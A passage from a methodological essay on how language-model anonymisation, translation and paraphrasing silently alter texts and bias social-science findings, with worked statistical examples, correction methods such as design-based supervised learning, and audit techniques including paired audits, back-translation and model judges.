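In *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026), Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues anonymised workplace interviews with small models on an ordinary computer. They report over 92% agreement on themes before and after anonymisation, and 94.8% alignment in sentiment for rewritten passages. One of their examples changes "Only I and the senior developer were allowed to test the prototype game" to "A limited number of staff were selected to test the pilot system." The rewrite drops the speaker and turns permission into selection,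 which sounds more like an honour. Nothing suggests a norm behind this, and loose paraphrasing is enough to explain it. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) includes a plainer error, in which a paraphrasing program turned vending machines built into apartment walls into walls "lined with jars".

### Respondents' descriptions of themselves

None of these studies measures whether rewriting changes how people describe their own ethnicity, faith or illness. A respondent may say "I'm a cripple" or "I'm a Gypsy" with pride, anger or irony, and a model may substitute "I have a disability" or "I am Roma". The new wording keeps the category, so a check of background facts would miss the change, but a study of stigma or identity would lose its evidence. To measure such edits, researchers could ask a model to remove only names and places from interviews, then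 have members of the groups concerned compare the original and edited self-descriptions.

### What participants are owed

Anonymised text has to protect participants as well as stay faithful to the original. Participants often speak on the understanding that nobody will identify them, and a team can't undo an exposure the way it can repeat an analysis. Models identified 26 to 40 speakers despite Presidio, so removing names may not be enough to protect them, although Li and colleagues deliberately chose transcripts that were easy to trace.

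However, much of the loss is avoidable. In *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024) anonymised celebrity biographies, which a program then sorted by occupation. Rewriting aimed only at privacy lowered the program's accuracy from 99.6% to 92.0%. When their system also aimed to keep occupations recognisable, accuracy was 96.0%, and an attacker identified about 53% of the people in both cases. In an example from *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026), replacing the one revealing phrase was enough, and paraphrasing the rest of the sentence made it less faithful but no safer.

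A team can also analyse the source text under restricted access and anonymise only what it publishes or shares. Running the model on its own computers avoids disclosing the interviews to a provider. If the study needs the same details that identify a person, as with the tenant's illness and faith, the team should protect the person and give up the part of the finding that depends on those details.

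## How an edit becomes a wrong finding

Edits lead to a wrong finding when they change many scores in a pattern that looks like a fact about the respondents. Softening an insult in one answer hardly affects a survey of 10,000 people. The harm depends on which answers the team processed and what it uses the scores for.

### Shift and compression

Suppose the sociologists score how much each tenant trusts the housing office, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let x be the score of the source text and y the score of the processed text. A simple model of how they relate is

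y = m·x + (1 − m)·v + e

Here v is the model's neutral point, the score that processing leaves unchanged on average. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of an answer's distance from the neutral point that remains after processing, so a lower m means stronger compression. The last term, e, is noise that averages zero. Tsirtsis and colleagues use this formula without the noise to describe how a language model changes the opinions in social media posts.

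With m = 0.7 and v = 0.6, an answer of 0.2 becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, and an answer of 0.8 becomes 0.74. If tenants average 0.2 in Berlin and 0.8 in Vienna, the gap between the cities falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

The average error in any group is (1 − m)(v − average x). Berlin's average rises by 0.12 and Vienna's falls by 0.06. With equal numbers of tenants in both cities, the overall average rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, so a team that compared only overall averages would underestimate the damage.

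Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of compression in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rewrite human texts, and report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, except when Llama 3 revised the grammar of research abstracts, where it rose. Without noise, variance is multiplied by m², so these reductions correspond to an m between about 0.89 and 0.71. The figures are for style rather than opinion, and all three models are old.

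Tsirtsis and colleagues chose a straight line because it allows exact results, but the relationships they estimated from edited posts were not linear. The paraphrased slurs did not follow a line either, since derogatory and taboo sentences ended up at nearly the same level. The formula is useful for working out which way an error will shift a result, but not for correcting a particular dataset.

### Differential error

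Differential error is measurement error whose size or direction differs between the groups being compared. It is easiest to see when a team processes only one group's answers. Suppose tenants in Dublin and Berlin are equally distrustful, with an average score of 0.20 in each city, and the team translates only the German answers. If the translation moves Berlin's average to 0.32, it creates a gap of 0.12 between the cities.

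Processing everyone in the same way does not solve the problem. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a study of how the choice of model affects research results, an unbiased regression on imperfect scores requires errors that average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. Compression violates this condition whenever two groups start at different distances from the neutral point, as Berlin and Vienna do.

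Applying the same rule to every group keeps the groups in the right order, but compression may be stronger in some languages than in others. Suppose m is 0.9 for German and 0.5 for Turkish, and v is 0.6 for both. German-speaking tenants then move from 0.3 to 0.33 and Turkish-speaking tenants from 0.2 to 0.40, so the less trusting group now looks more trusting.

Compression alone does not make a difference harder to detect. If m is the same for everyone and there is no noise, the gap between two groups and the spread within each group shrink by the same factor, so a significance test gives the same result as before. Compression can still lead to a wrong estimate of the size of the difference, or a wrong count of tenants above some threshold. Noise can hide a real difference, because it widens the spread within each group without widening the gap between them.

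Sourati and colleagues tested whether known links between word use and personal traits survive rewriting. In 710 original texts, men used fewer words for negative emotions than women did, by 0.25 standard deviations. After rewriting, the difference was 0.09 and no longer statistically significant. If rewriting had shrunk all differences between texts by the same proportion, this standardised difference would not have changed, so the rewriting probably added noise or changed men's and women's texts differently.

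Other links survived, such as the correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words, which was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. Sourati and colleagues' count of lost links exaggerates the loss, because some of those links barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance.

In another test, they trained classifiers to recognise authors' traits from the original texts, then ran the classifiers on the rewritten texts. The classifiers now labelled more authors as Democrats, including some Republicans. This is differential error too, because a study that inferred party from the rewritten texts would misclassify Republicans more often than Democrats.

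### The score as outcome and as predictor

A regression slope estimates how much an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one unit. Compression has opposite effects on the slope depending on whether the outcome or the predictor comes from the processed text.

Suppose trust falls by 0.05 for every year a tenant has waited for repairs. Trust is the outcome here, and processing multiplies the slope by m. With m = 0.7, the team would find a fall of only 0.035 per year. Noise that is unrelated to waiting time makes the estimate less precise but does not shift it.

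Now suppose the team uses trust to predict how many residents' meetings a tenant attends. Processing multiplies this slope by

m·Var(x) / (m²·Var(x) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The table shows the result for m = 0.7 when the source scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Multiplier when trust is the outcome | Multiplier when trust is the predictor |
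|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The multiplier can exceed 1 because compression spreads the same difference in attendance over a narrower range of trust scores, which makes each point of trust look more important. The multiplier exceeds 1 whenever Var(e) is smaller than m(1 − m)·Var(x).

*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains that random error in several predictors can bias a slope in any direction, as can systematic or differential error. Researchers sometimes argue that measurement error only makes their findings conservative. According to the same guide, that holds for purely random error in a single predictor with a linear effect.

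Standardising the scores removes the exaggeration because it stretches the compressed range back out. Wu and colleagues, whose anonymization gap uses the same standardised scores, write the anonymised score as A = ρR + u, where u is the part unrelated to the raw score R. If the anonymised score contains nothing about the outcome that the raw score lacks, the slope is multiplied by the correlation ρ and the share of variation explained is multiplied by ρ². With ρ at about 0.9, the effect in their credit study should have fallen by about 10%, but it fell by 20% to 23%. The controls for each company's finances could explain the larger fall, because they remove some of the genuine variation in a score but leave the noise.

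*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) studies regressions in which the predictor is a model's yes-or-no label for whether each text belongs to the group of interest. When the model misses a text that belongs, that text is counted in the comparison group, which distorts both groups. In the paper's application, correcting the misses removed all of the bias, and correcting the false positives removed none. Softening mostly produces misses, because it turns insulting answers into polite ones.

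### When an edit does no harm

An edit is harmless to a study if the construct does not depend on the feature that changed. If the sociologists only want to know which problems tenants mention, "those crooks never fixed the boiler" and "the office has not repaired the boiler" both count as a complaint about heating.

Some edits change what a study measures without changing its conclusion. If translation raised every trust score by 0.1, the averages would be wrong, and so would comparisons with untranslated answers or last year's survey, but comparisons among translated answers would still be right.

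Defining the construct doesn't quite settle the matter, because whoever scores the text may react to features that should be irrelevant. For example, several models changed their sentiment labels for tweets when the dialect changed.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

The same model shifts similar answers in the same direction, and adding more texts does not reduce that shift. The common defence of imperfect processing, that errors average out over thousands of texts, therefore applies only to random errors.

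Suppose the processed scores in Berlin have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 tenants, the 95% confidence interval for average trust is about 0.32 ± 0.04. With 10,000 tenants, it is about 0.32 ± 0.004. The true average is 0.20, so neither interval contains it, and the larger sample only makes the team more confident in the wrong number.

With large samples, even a trivial edit can produce a false finding. If translation raises one group's scores by 0.01, a comparison with 100 people per group would almost certainly not detect it. With 10,000 per group, the false difference would be about 3.5 times its standard error, which most journals would accept as strong evidence.

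Running the same model several times doesn't reveal this kind of error either. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) used a Qwen model to score 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The scores agreed almost perfectly across five runs, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, but their correlations with what the same organisations had reported in a survey were only 0.03 to 0.18. Business associations sounded more concerned in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities showed a smaller or opposite difference. Some of the gap may not be measurement error, because organisations may express themselves differently in public.

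Using several models helps only as far as their errors differ. If k models have equally large errors and every pair of errors has the correlation r, averaging the models multiplies the error variance by

r + (1 − r)/k

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. With errors that correlated, averaging three models shrinks the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. The paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Errors in text editing are probably less correlated than in forecasting, where an event that nobody could foresee gives every forecaster the same error. But these percentages apply only to errors that vary from text to text. Averaging does not reduce a shift that all the models share, and the models that edited Twitter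 posts mostly shifted them in the same direction.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models used as judges and proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. However, no fixed rule it tested worked best for every pattern of shared errors.

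### Wrong conclusions from model labels

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how model errors affect findings, and it concerns labels. It collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science, with human labels for each, and had 18 models label the texts using several prompts per task. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, it ran one regression with the human labels and another with a model's labels.

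A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that they did, or reversed its direction. To give hypotheses with and without a real difference equal weight, Baumann and colleagues calculated

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The false positive rate is the share of hypotheses with no difference in the human labels that were wrongly found to have one, and the other two rates are shares of the hypotheses with a difference. GPT-4o had the best result, with rates of 26%, 32% and 4%, which give a risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, only slightly better than labels assigned at random (53%).

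Some of these mistakes are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong although the estimates may be almost the same. Mistakes were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the human-based estimate in only 2.7% of cases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

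The accuracy of the labels was a poor guide to whether the conclusions were right. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Baumann and colleagues created artificial labels that were as accurate as the models' labels but had random errors. For several models and tasks, the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than the artificial ones, as one would expect if the model's errors were related to the groups being compared.

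The 31% figure does not apply to edited text, because the models in this study left the texts intact. The statistical mechanism still applies, however. A regression uses only the scores, so an error has the same effect on the slope whether it arose when a model softened the text or when it scored the result. A translation that preserves 93% of the insults could therefore still produce a false difference between groups if the other 7% come mostly from one group. A project that uses a model to both edit and score texts has both kinds of error, which may add up or partly cancel. To measure the risk for edited text directly, researchers would have to test the same hypotheses on the original and edited versions of the same texts. The comparison of word use and personal traits by Sourati and colleagues is a small step in that direction.

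### Correcting an analysis with hand-coded texts

A team that has hand-coded some of its texts can estimate the error and remove it from the results. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL) for this. It replaces each text's score with

ỹ = g + (R/p)·(Y − g)

Here g is a prediction based on the model's score and other known facts about the text, and Y is the human code. R is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the researcher would select it for coding. For texts that nobody coded, ỹ is just g. For coded texts, the method multiplies the prediction's error by 1/p, so that each coded text also represents similar texts that nobody coded.

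Suppose the team has 10,000 answers, half in English and half translated from German, and wants to know how many contain an insult. It picks 500 at random for hand-coding, so p = 0.05 and each correction is multiplied by 20. To keep the arithmetic simple, let g be the model's own yes-or-no label and let the sample contain exactly 250 answers of each kind.

| | Translated from German | English |
|---|---|---|
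| All answers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Insults according to the model | 400 (8%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Hand-coded answers | 250 | 250 |
| Insults the model missed | 32 | 4 |
| Insults the model wrongly reported | 2 | 4 |
| Correction | 20 × (32 − 2) = +600 | 20 × (4 − 4) = 0 |
| Corrected number | 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |

Without the correction, German tenants would seem far more polite than English-speaking ones, but the correction removes this difference. The individual values look absurd, since a missed insult gets a ỹ of 20 and a false alarm gets −19, but their average is right, and a regression can use them as its outcome. In practice, g comes from a separate statistical model that learns to predict the human codes. The team trains this model on different texts from those it is applied to, so that it can't memorise the codes.

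The method was built for labelling errors, but it makes no assumption about why the scores are wrong, so it works equally well if a translation removed the insult before the model scored the text. The researcher must know p, and every text must have some chance of selection, which rules out coding only the answers that look suspicious.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real dataset of toxic comments, the toxicity rate estimated from a model's uncorrected labels was off by about 35 percentage points. Correction with DSL, using 100 human codes, reduced the average bias to practically zero.

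### How much the correction gains

DSL removes bias, but the hand-coding limits its precision. In the table above, the corrected share for the German answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5 if the team used only its 250 human codes. For the English answers, where the model was nearly always right, the margin falls from 5 to about 2.5. The model's scores therefore improve precision least where its edits cause the most error. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each category, instead of only its final choice, can make such corrections more efficient.

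Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared DSL with prediction-powered inference (PPI). PPI fits the regression to the model's labels, uses the hand-coded texts to estimate how much those labels distort the result, and subtracts the distortion. The benchmark covered four datasets and four labelling models, and repeated each test 250 times. It measured how close each method's estimates came to those that a regression on expert labels for every text would give.

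On average, both methods came closer than the hand-coded sample alone, and DSL usually did better than PPI. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than both PPI and the hand-coded sample at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods also became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests hand-coding 5% to 10% of a corpus, which is plenty for 10,000 answers but yields only 50 to 100 codes for a survey of 1,000.

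Baumann and colleagues report less favourable results. In their tests, corrections greatly reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points, compared with mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. The two studies may disagree because they measured performance differently. An estimate can be closer to the truth on average but still have an interval too wide for statistical significance. A team can easily calculate the interval from human labels alone and the corrected interval. If the corrected one is hardly narrower, the model's labels have added little.

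The original form of DSL applies only when the text supplies the outcome. For text that supplies a predictor, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists other software, including pspa, an R package that handles both outcomes and predictors. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends that the people who check a predictor not know the outcome, so that it can't influence their judgement.

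### Why coders must read the source text

All these corrections treat the human codes as the truth. Suppose the coders in the example had read the English translations of the 250 German answers. They would have found insults in about 20, as the model did, instead of 50. The correction would have been close to zero, and the false difference between German- and English-speaking tenants would have remained, with a narrow confidence interval.

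*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) explains that if human codes are biased, DSL passes the bias on to the result, because it estimates what the coding procedure would have produced for every text. Hand-coding more translations would therefore not remove the bias.

Their remedy for imperfect coders could also help a team that can afford only a little bilingual coding. Ordinary coders label a random sample, and an expert judges a random part of it again. The corrected score is

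ỹ = g + (R/p)·(h − g) + (R·V/(p·q))·(A − h)

Here A is the expert's judgement, h is a prediction of that judgement from the ordinary codes and other information, V is 1 if the expert judged the text, and q is the probability that the expert judges a text in the sample. When the ordinary codes contained useful information, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's judgements alone, in simulations and on comments from Wikipedia editors.

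Chew and Williams did not test translations, but the method makes no assumption about why the ordinary codes are wrong. English-speaking coders could therefore read 500 translations while a Turkish speaker reads the source texts of a random 100. The Turkish speaker should judge each answer before seeing its translation or the other codes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, likewise showed annotators model output only after their first judgement, because seeing it earlier might have anchored them.

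## How to detect silent edits

People who can read the source language are best at detecting silent edits, but few teams can pay them to read both versions of every text. A practical approach is to have people read a sample closely and use automatic tools to compare all the texts.

### A paired audit of 5,000 complaints

A paired audit measures the same feature in texts before and after a model processes them, then compares the results. Suppose a city's tenants have sent in 4,000 complaints in German and 1,000 in Turkish. A language model translates them all into English, and a research team wants to know which group is more hostile towards the housing office.

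The team first stores every complaint unaltered, under the same number as its translation. Before looking at any translations, it lists the features that hostility depends on, such as insults, threats, accusations and sarcasm, so that it can't decide later that the changes it found don't matter.

Next, the team draws a sample that overrepresents extreme, dialectal and sensitive complaints, because a model is more likely to change them and the changes do more damage. The team has to select these complaints by their source text, perhaps with a word list for each language, since a softened complaint no longer looks extreme in English.

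| Complaints | Total | Audited | Complaints each audited text represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: extreme, dialectal or sensitive | 800 | 200 | 4 |
| German: other | 3,200 | 200 | 16 |
| Turkish: extreme, dialectal or sensitive | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Turkish: other | 800 | 200 | 4 |

Bilingual coders then score the hostility of each text from 0 to 4 without knowing whether it is a source text or a model's output. Shuffling the versions would be enough to hide this if the model had only cleaned or paraphrased the complaints, but coders can recognize a translation by its language. The team can make this harder by mixing in complaints that tenants wrote in English, translations by people, and German and Turkish translations of English complaints. No coder should score both versions of a complaint. One coder can score the source texts for half of the complaints and the translations for the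 other half, while a second coder does the reverse, so that a stricter coder affects both versions equally.

The invented results below show why the team has to compare groups as well as overall averages.

| Complaints | Average, source texts | Average, translations |
|---|---|---|
| German: extreme, dialectal or sensitive | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| German: other | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Turkish: extreme, dialectal or sensitive | 3.0 | 1.8 |
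| Turkish: other | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| All German, weighted | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| All Turkish, weighted | 1.24 | 0.84 |

The weighted average for the German source texts is (800 × 3.0 + 3,200 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 1.24. The two groups are equally hostile, but the translations make German-speaking tenants look 0.22 points more hostile. Without weights, the drop for Turkish would appear to be 0.7 points instead of 0.4, because the sample contains so many extreme complaints. The team should also compare standard deviations and the share of texts that score 4 to detect a loss of extremes.

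Finally, the coders see each pair side by side and mark every edit that changes a feature on the list. This catches small changes that separate scores miss and gives some evidence about causes. If the model translated an insult harshly in ten complaints and mildly in an eleventh, a gap in its vocabulary is probably not the cause. Such a gap is more likely if the model got the word wrong every time. The separate scores can also serve as the hand codes for a statistical correction, because the team knows each complaint's chance of selection.

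### Baselines

Translators soften texts too, and coders may apply the hostility scale differently in Turkish and English, so a drop from 3.0 to 1.8 may not be entirely due to the model. Comparing the model's translation with a human translation of the same complaints controls for both effects. If the human translation averages 2.6, the model's is 0.8 points milder, and the coders read both in the same language.

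*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a rewrite makes a scientific finding sound more or less certain. When five models rewrote findings as news, 44% to 75% of the rewrites differed in certainty from the original, compared with 24% of news texts that people had written about the same findings. The comparison is rough, since the human writers had their own editorial aims and may have known more about the research than a single sentence conveyed.

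A simple tool can serve as another baseline. If a model's task is to remove "um" and "uh" from transcripts, a script can remove those words and change nothing else. If the model's version is less hostile than the script's, removing fillers doesn't explain the difference. No such script exists for translation, but a conventional translation program can show how much hostility is lost even without a chat model.

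The team also needs coders to score some source texts twice, to measure regression to the mean. Suppose the complaints that first scored 4 average 3.6 when the coders score the same source texts again, and 2.9 when they score the translations. Of the 1.1-point drop, 0.4 would have appeared without translation, which leaves 0.7 to attribute to translation.

### How many pairs to read

Two hundred pairs are enough to estimate an average change. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error is 1.96 / √200, or about 0.14 points. Rare edits need more. If a share r of all translations contains a bad edit, the probability that a random sample of n pairs contains none is

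(1 − r)ⁿ

If 1.5% of pairs contain a bad edit, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 200 pairs is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that finds no bad edits in 200 pairs therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1.5%, which would be 75 of the 5,000 complaints. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with finding none in n pairs is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600 pairs. These figures assume that the coders notice every bad edit. If they notice only 80%, a team that finds none in 200 pairs can't rule out a rate of about 1.9%.

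Now suppose the model ruins 5% of the Turkish complaints and none of the German ones. A simple random sample of 200 from all 5,000 would contain about 40 Turkish complaints, and the chance that none of them is ruined is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. Even if the team found no ruined complaints in that sample, the true rate among Turkish complaints could still be about 7%. If the team instead samples 200 Turkish complaints, the chance of missing the problem is practically zero. If it suspects that edits affect an even smaller group, such as older tenants who write in a regional dialect, it has to sample that group separately.

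### Comparing words and counting protected items

A program can compare a cleaned, anonymised or copy-edited text with the original and mark every inserted, deleted or replaced word, like tracked changes in a word processor. This catches changes nobody thought to look for, but it marks a deleted "um" the same way as a deleted "not", so someone still has to find the changes that matter.

Counting protected items, which are words that processing should leave alone, such as negations, slurs, pronouns and hedges, narrows the search. The team should compare the counts text by text, because a "not" deleted from one complaint and another added elsewhere leave the total unchanged. Even then, a count misses a negation that moves within a sentence, as when "I didn't say they lied" becomes "I said they didn't lie". It also misses any insult that is not on the list. Across languages it raises false alarms,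 as when "unfreundlich" correctly becomes "not friendly", which adds a negation.

Positive and negative words also need separate counts. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models revising the student essays on self-driving cars increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each by less than 5%. A score that subtracts negative words from positive ones would hide much of both increases.

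Numbers are the easiest items to protect. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and used simple rules to compare numbers and units. The rules caught every planted change to a number or unit and flagged only 0.8% of the unmodified passages. But they also flagged 38% of harmless changes, such as a different way of writing thousands.

A more elaborate version of this idea compares facts that a program extracts from each document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) does this for 52 kinds of document. For a recipe, the program extracts ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g sharply lowers the similarity score, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. Models made pairs of edits that should have cancelled out, such as splitting a ledger into several files and merging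 them again. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about a quarter of the content on average, mostly through a few severe errors. General similarity measures and a model acting as judge accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores. Free-text complaints have no fixed structure, so a similar check would need a person or another model to extract whom each tenant blames and for what.

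### Why similar texts can express opposite opinions

Many teams check a model's output with embedding similarity, which compares the embeddings of the two texts:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum you get by multiplying them number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction. However, the score depends heavily on topic and wording. In the invented example below, word overlap is the number of distinct words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined.

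| Sentence | Opinion | Word overlap with source |
|---|---|---|
| I do not trust the housing office | Source | – |
| I do trust the housing office | Reversed | 0.86 |
| Those people at the council have lost my confidence | Same | 0.07 |

Similarity scores can miss a reversed opinion, since reversing it may take only one word, while a faithful paraphrase can change nearly all of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning has changed, which it does when their similarity to the original falls below 0.60. The check missed all 56 edits that changed the meaning, none of which scored below 0.83. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence in which funding "may be available" was more similar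 to a negated version (0.98) than to one in which it "may very well be available" (0.96).

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Even when Frias chose the cut-off that worked best on the test data, it was right at most 58% of the time, with altered and faithful texts weighted equally. The embeddings do contain some information about meaning. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the source, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But in real use, paraphrases share far fewer words with the source than reversals do. The reason for the failure is general, but the percentages are uncertain because the tests used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

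Similarity also misses changes in style. Uluslu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's corrections and paraphrases of learners' essays hid much of the evidence of the writers' native languages. On an embedding measure of similarity to the expert's version, the corrections still scored 0.92 and the paraphrases 0.85. Similarity doesn't reliably rank the difficult texts either. In Skórski's Polish translations, tweets about a hurricane had the lowest average similarity (0.84), yet a model acting as judge gave them one of its two highest ratings. The hate speech collection had a higher similarity (0.87) but one of the lowest ratings. A low score is still useful for finding gross failures, such as an empty output or a missing paragraph.

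### Classifiers on both versions

A program that scores hostility can process all 5,000 complaints and their translations, so it is good at detecting a shift in the average score or a gap between languages. Loiseau and colleagues have released a free software library that runs this kind of test on anonymised text. The team should score both versions with the same classifier, without retraining it on the processed text.

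A classifier can miss softening if it reacts mainly to the topic. Belem and colleagues tested existing programs that rate the certainty of one text at a time. The programs gave uniformly high scores, which left little room to tell moderate from strong certainty, so they missed changes the researchers had made on purpose. The team can check its classifier directly against the audited pairs. If the coders find a drop of 0.4 points in the Turkish complaints and the classifier measures 0.1 in the same texts, the team shouldn't trust the classifier's results for the rest.

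### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the English text back into the original language so that someone can compare the result with the source. If the source is German, the method suits a German reader who knows no English, but it is less help to an English-speaking team that can't read German, because both texts being compared are in German.

A back-translation can match the original exactly even when the English is wrong. Suppose a tenant writes "Das sind alles Gauner", roughly "They're all crooks", and the model translates this as "They're all rascals", which sounds almost affectionate. Because "Gauner" is also a possible German word for "rascals", the back-translation may reproduce the tenant's sentence word for word, even though the coders are working with "rascals".

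The back-translation can also hide an edit by restoring the wording usual in that kind of text. In one of Oksanen's tests, the English manual had "must" in an instruction to collect used oil, and the Estonian version had a planted "should". A small language model translated it back into English as "must", so the error vanished. After Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, the share of weakened obligations visible in the back-translation fell from 94% to 30%, even though a standard measure of translation quality rose from 80.0 to 84.9. A survey team is unlikely to train its own translator in this way, but even with the untrained model, only 70% of the words replaced by their opposites and 85% of the removed negations were visible.

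Back-translation can also raise false alarms, because the second translation can introduce errors. *M-GATE* (2026), which ranks models by round-trip translation in 29 languages, acknowledges that its scores combine translation quality in both directions.

Back-translation works better for deciding which texts to read first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) applied it to English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and ranked passages by how much of the original wording was missing after back-translation. The worst-ranked 20% contained 67% of the major errors. However, the test set deliberately included many risky passages, which makes ranking easier, and a method without back-translation did slightly better, at 71%.

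### Repeated runs and a second model

Translating each complaint three times reveals word choices that vary by chance. If "Verbrecher" comes out as "crooks", "criminals" and "unhelpful people", a bilingual coder should read that complaint. If all three translations use "unhelpful people", the method misses the change. Removing the randomness doesn't help either. When Belem and colleagues made the models always choose the most probable token, changes in certainty became more common, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain.

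Comparing a model's output with a second model's can reveal misreadings that only the first makes, such as missing a regional insult. If both models soften the insult, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence of accuracy.

### A model as judge

The team can also use a language model to check whether both versions mean the same thing. This is the most flexible automatic check because the team can ask about any feature. It can also catch reversals of meaning that similarity scores miss. Its reliability depends on the surrounding text and on the question asked.

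In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one small change in each of 80 English passages, for example turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged whether the meaning had survived. They then judged versions in which one of them, Gemma 4 31B, had also reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In a third round, the judges saw these rewrites again with a short checklist of changes to look for, such as changes in certainty, frequency, negation and scope. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

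| Judge | Planted change only | Change within a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

A judge may detect a change and still approve the rewrite. DeepSeek approved one while mentioning a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", although that change alters the claim. This matters for translation and paraphrase, where all the wording around an edit changes too.

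The benefit of the checklist is harder to interpret. In 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau's study examined more closely, the rewording had also changed something else, so a judge with the checklist may have rejected a passage for another reason. The test also included no faithful full paraphrases, so it doesn't show how many good rewrites a judge with the checklist would reject. With the checklist, GLM rejected 8 of 77 harmless versions that differed from the source only in a heading.

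Requiring two language models to accept an edit is a stricter check than relying on one. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), gpt-oss-120b alone accepted 58% to 68% of planted changes that made an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. At most 18% were accepted by both gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model. gpt-oss-120b had written the planted changes, which may have made it more lenient.

A high approval rate also means little if the model barely changed the texts. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites prompts to test other models, therefore reports how much of the text changed alongside the judge's verdicts. Embedding similarity added nothing for this purpose because it largely followed the verdicts.

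### How well automatic judges agree with people

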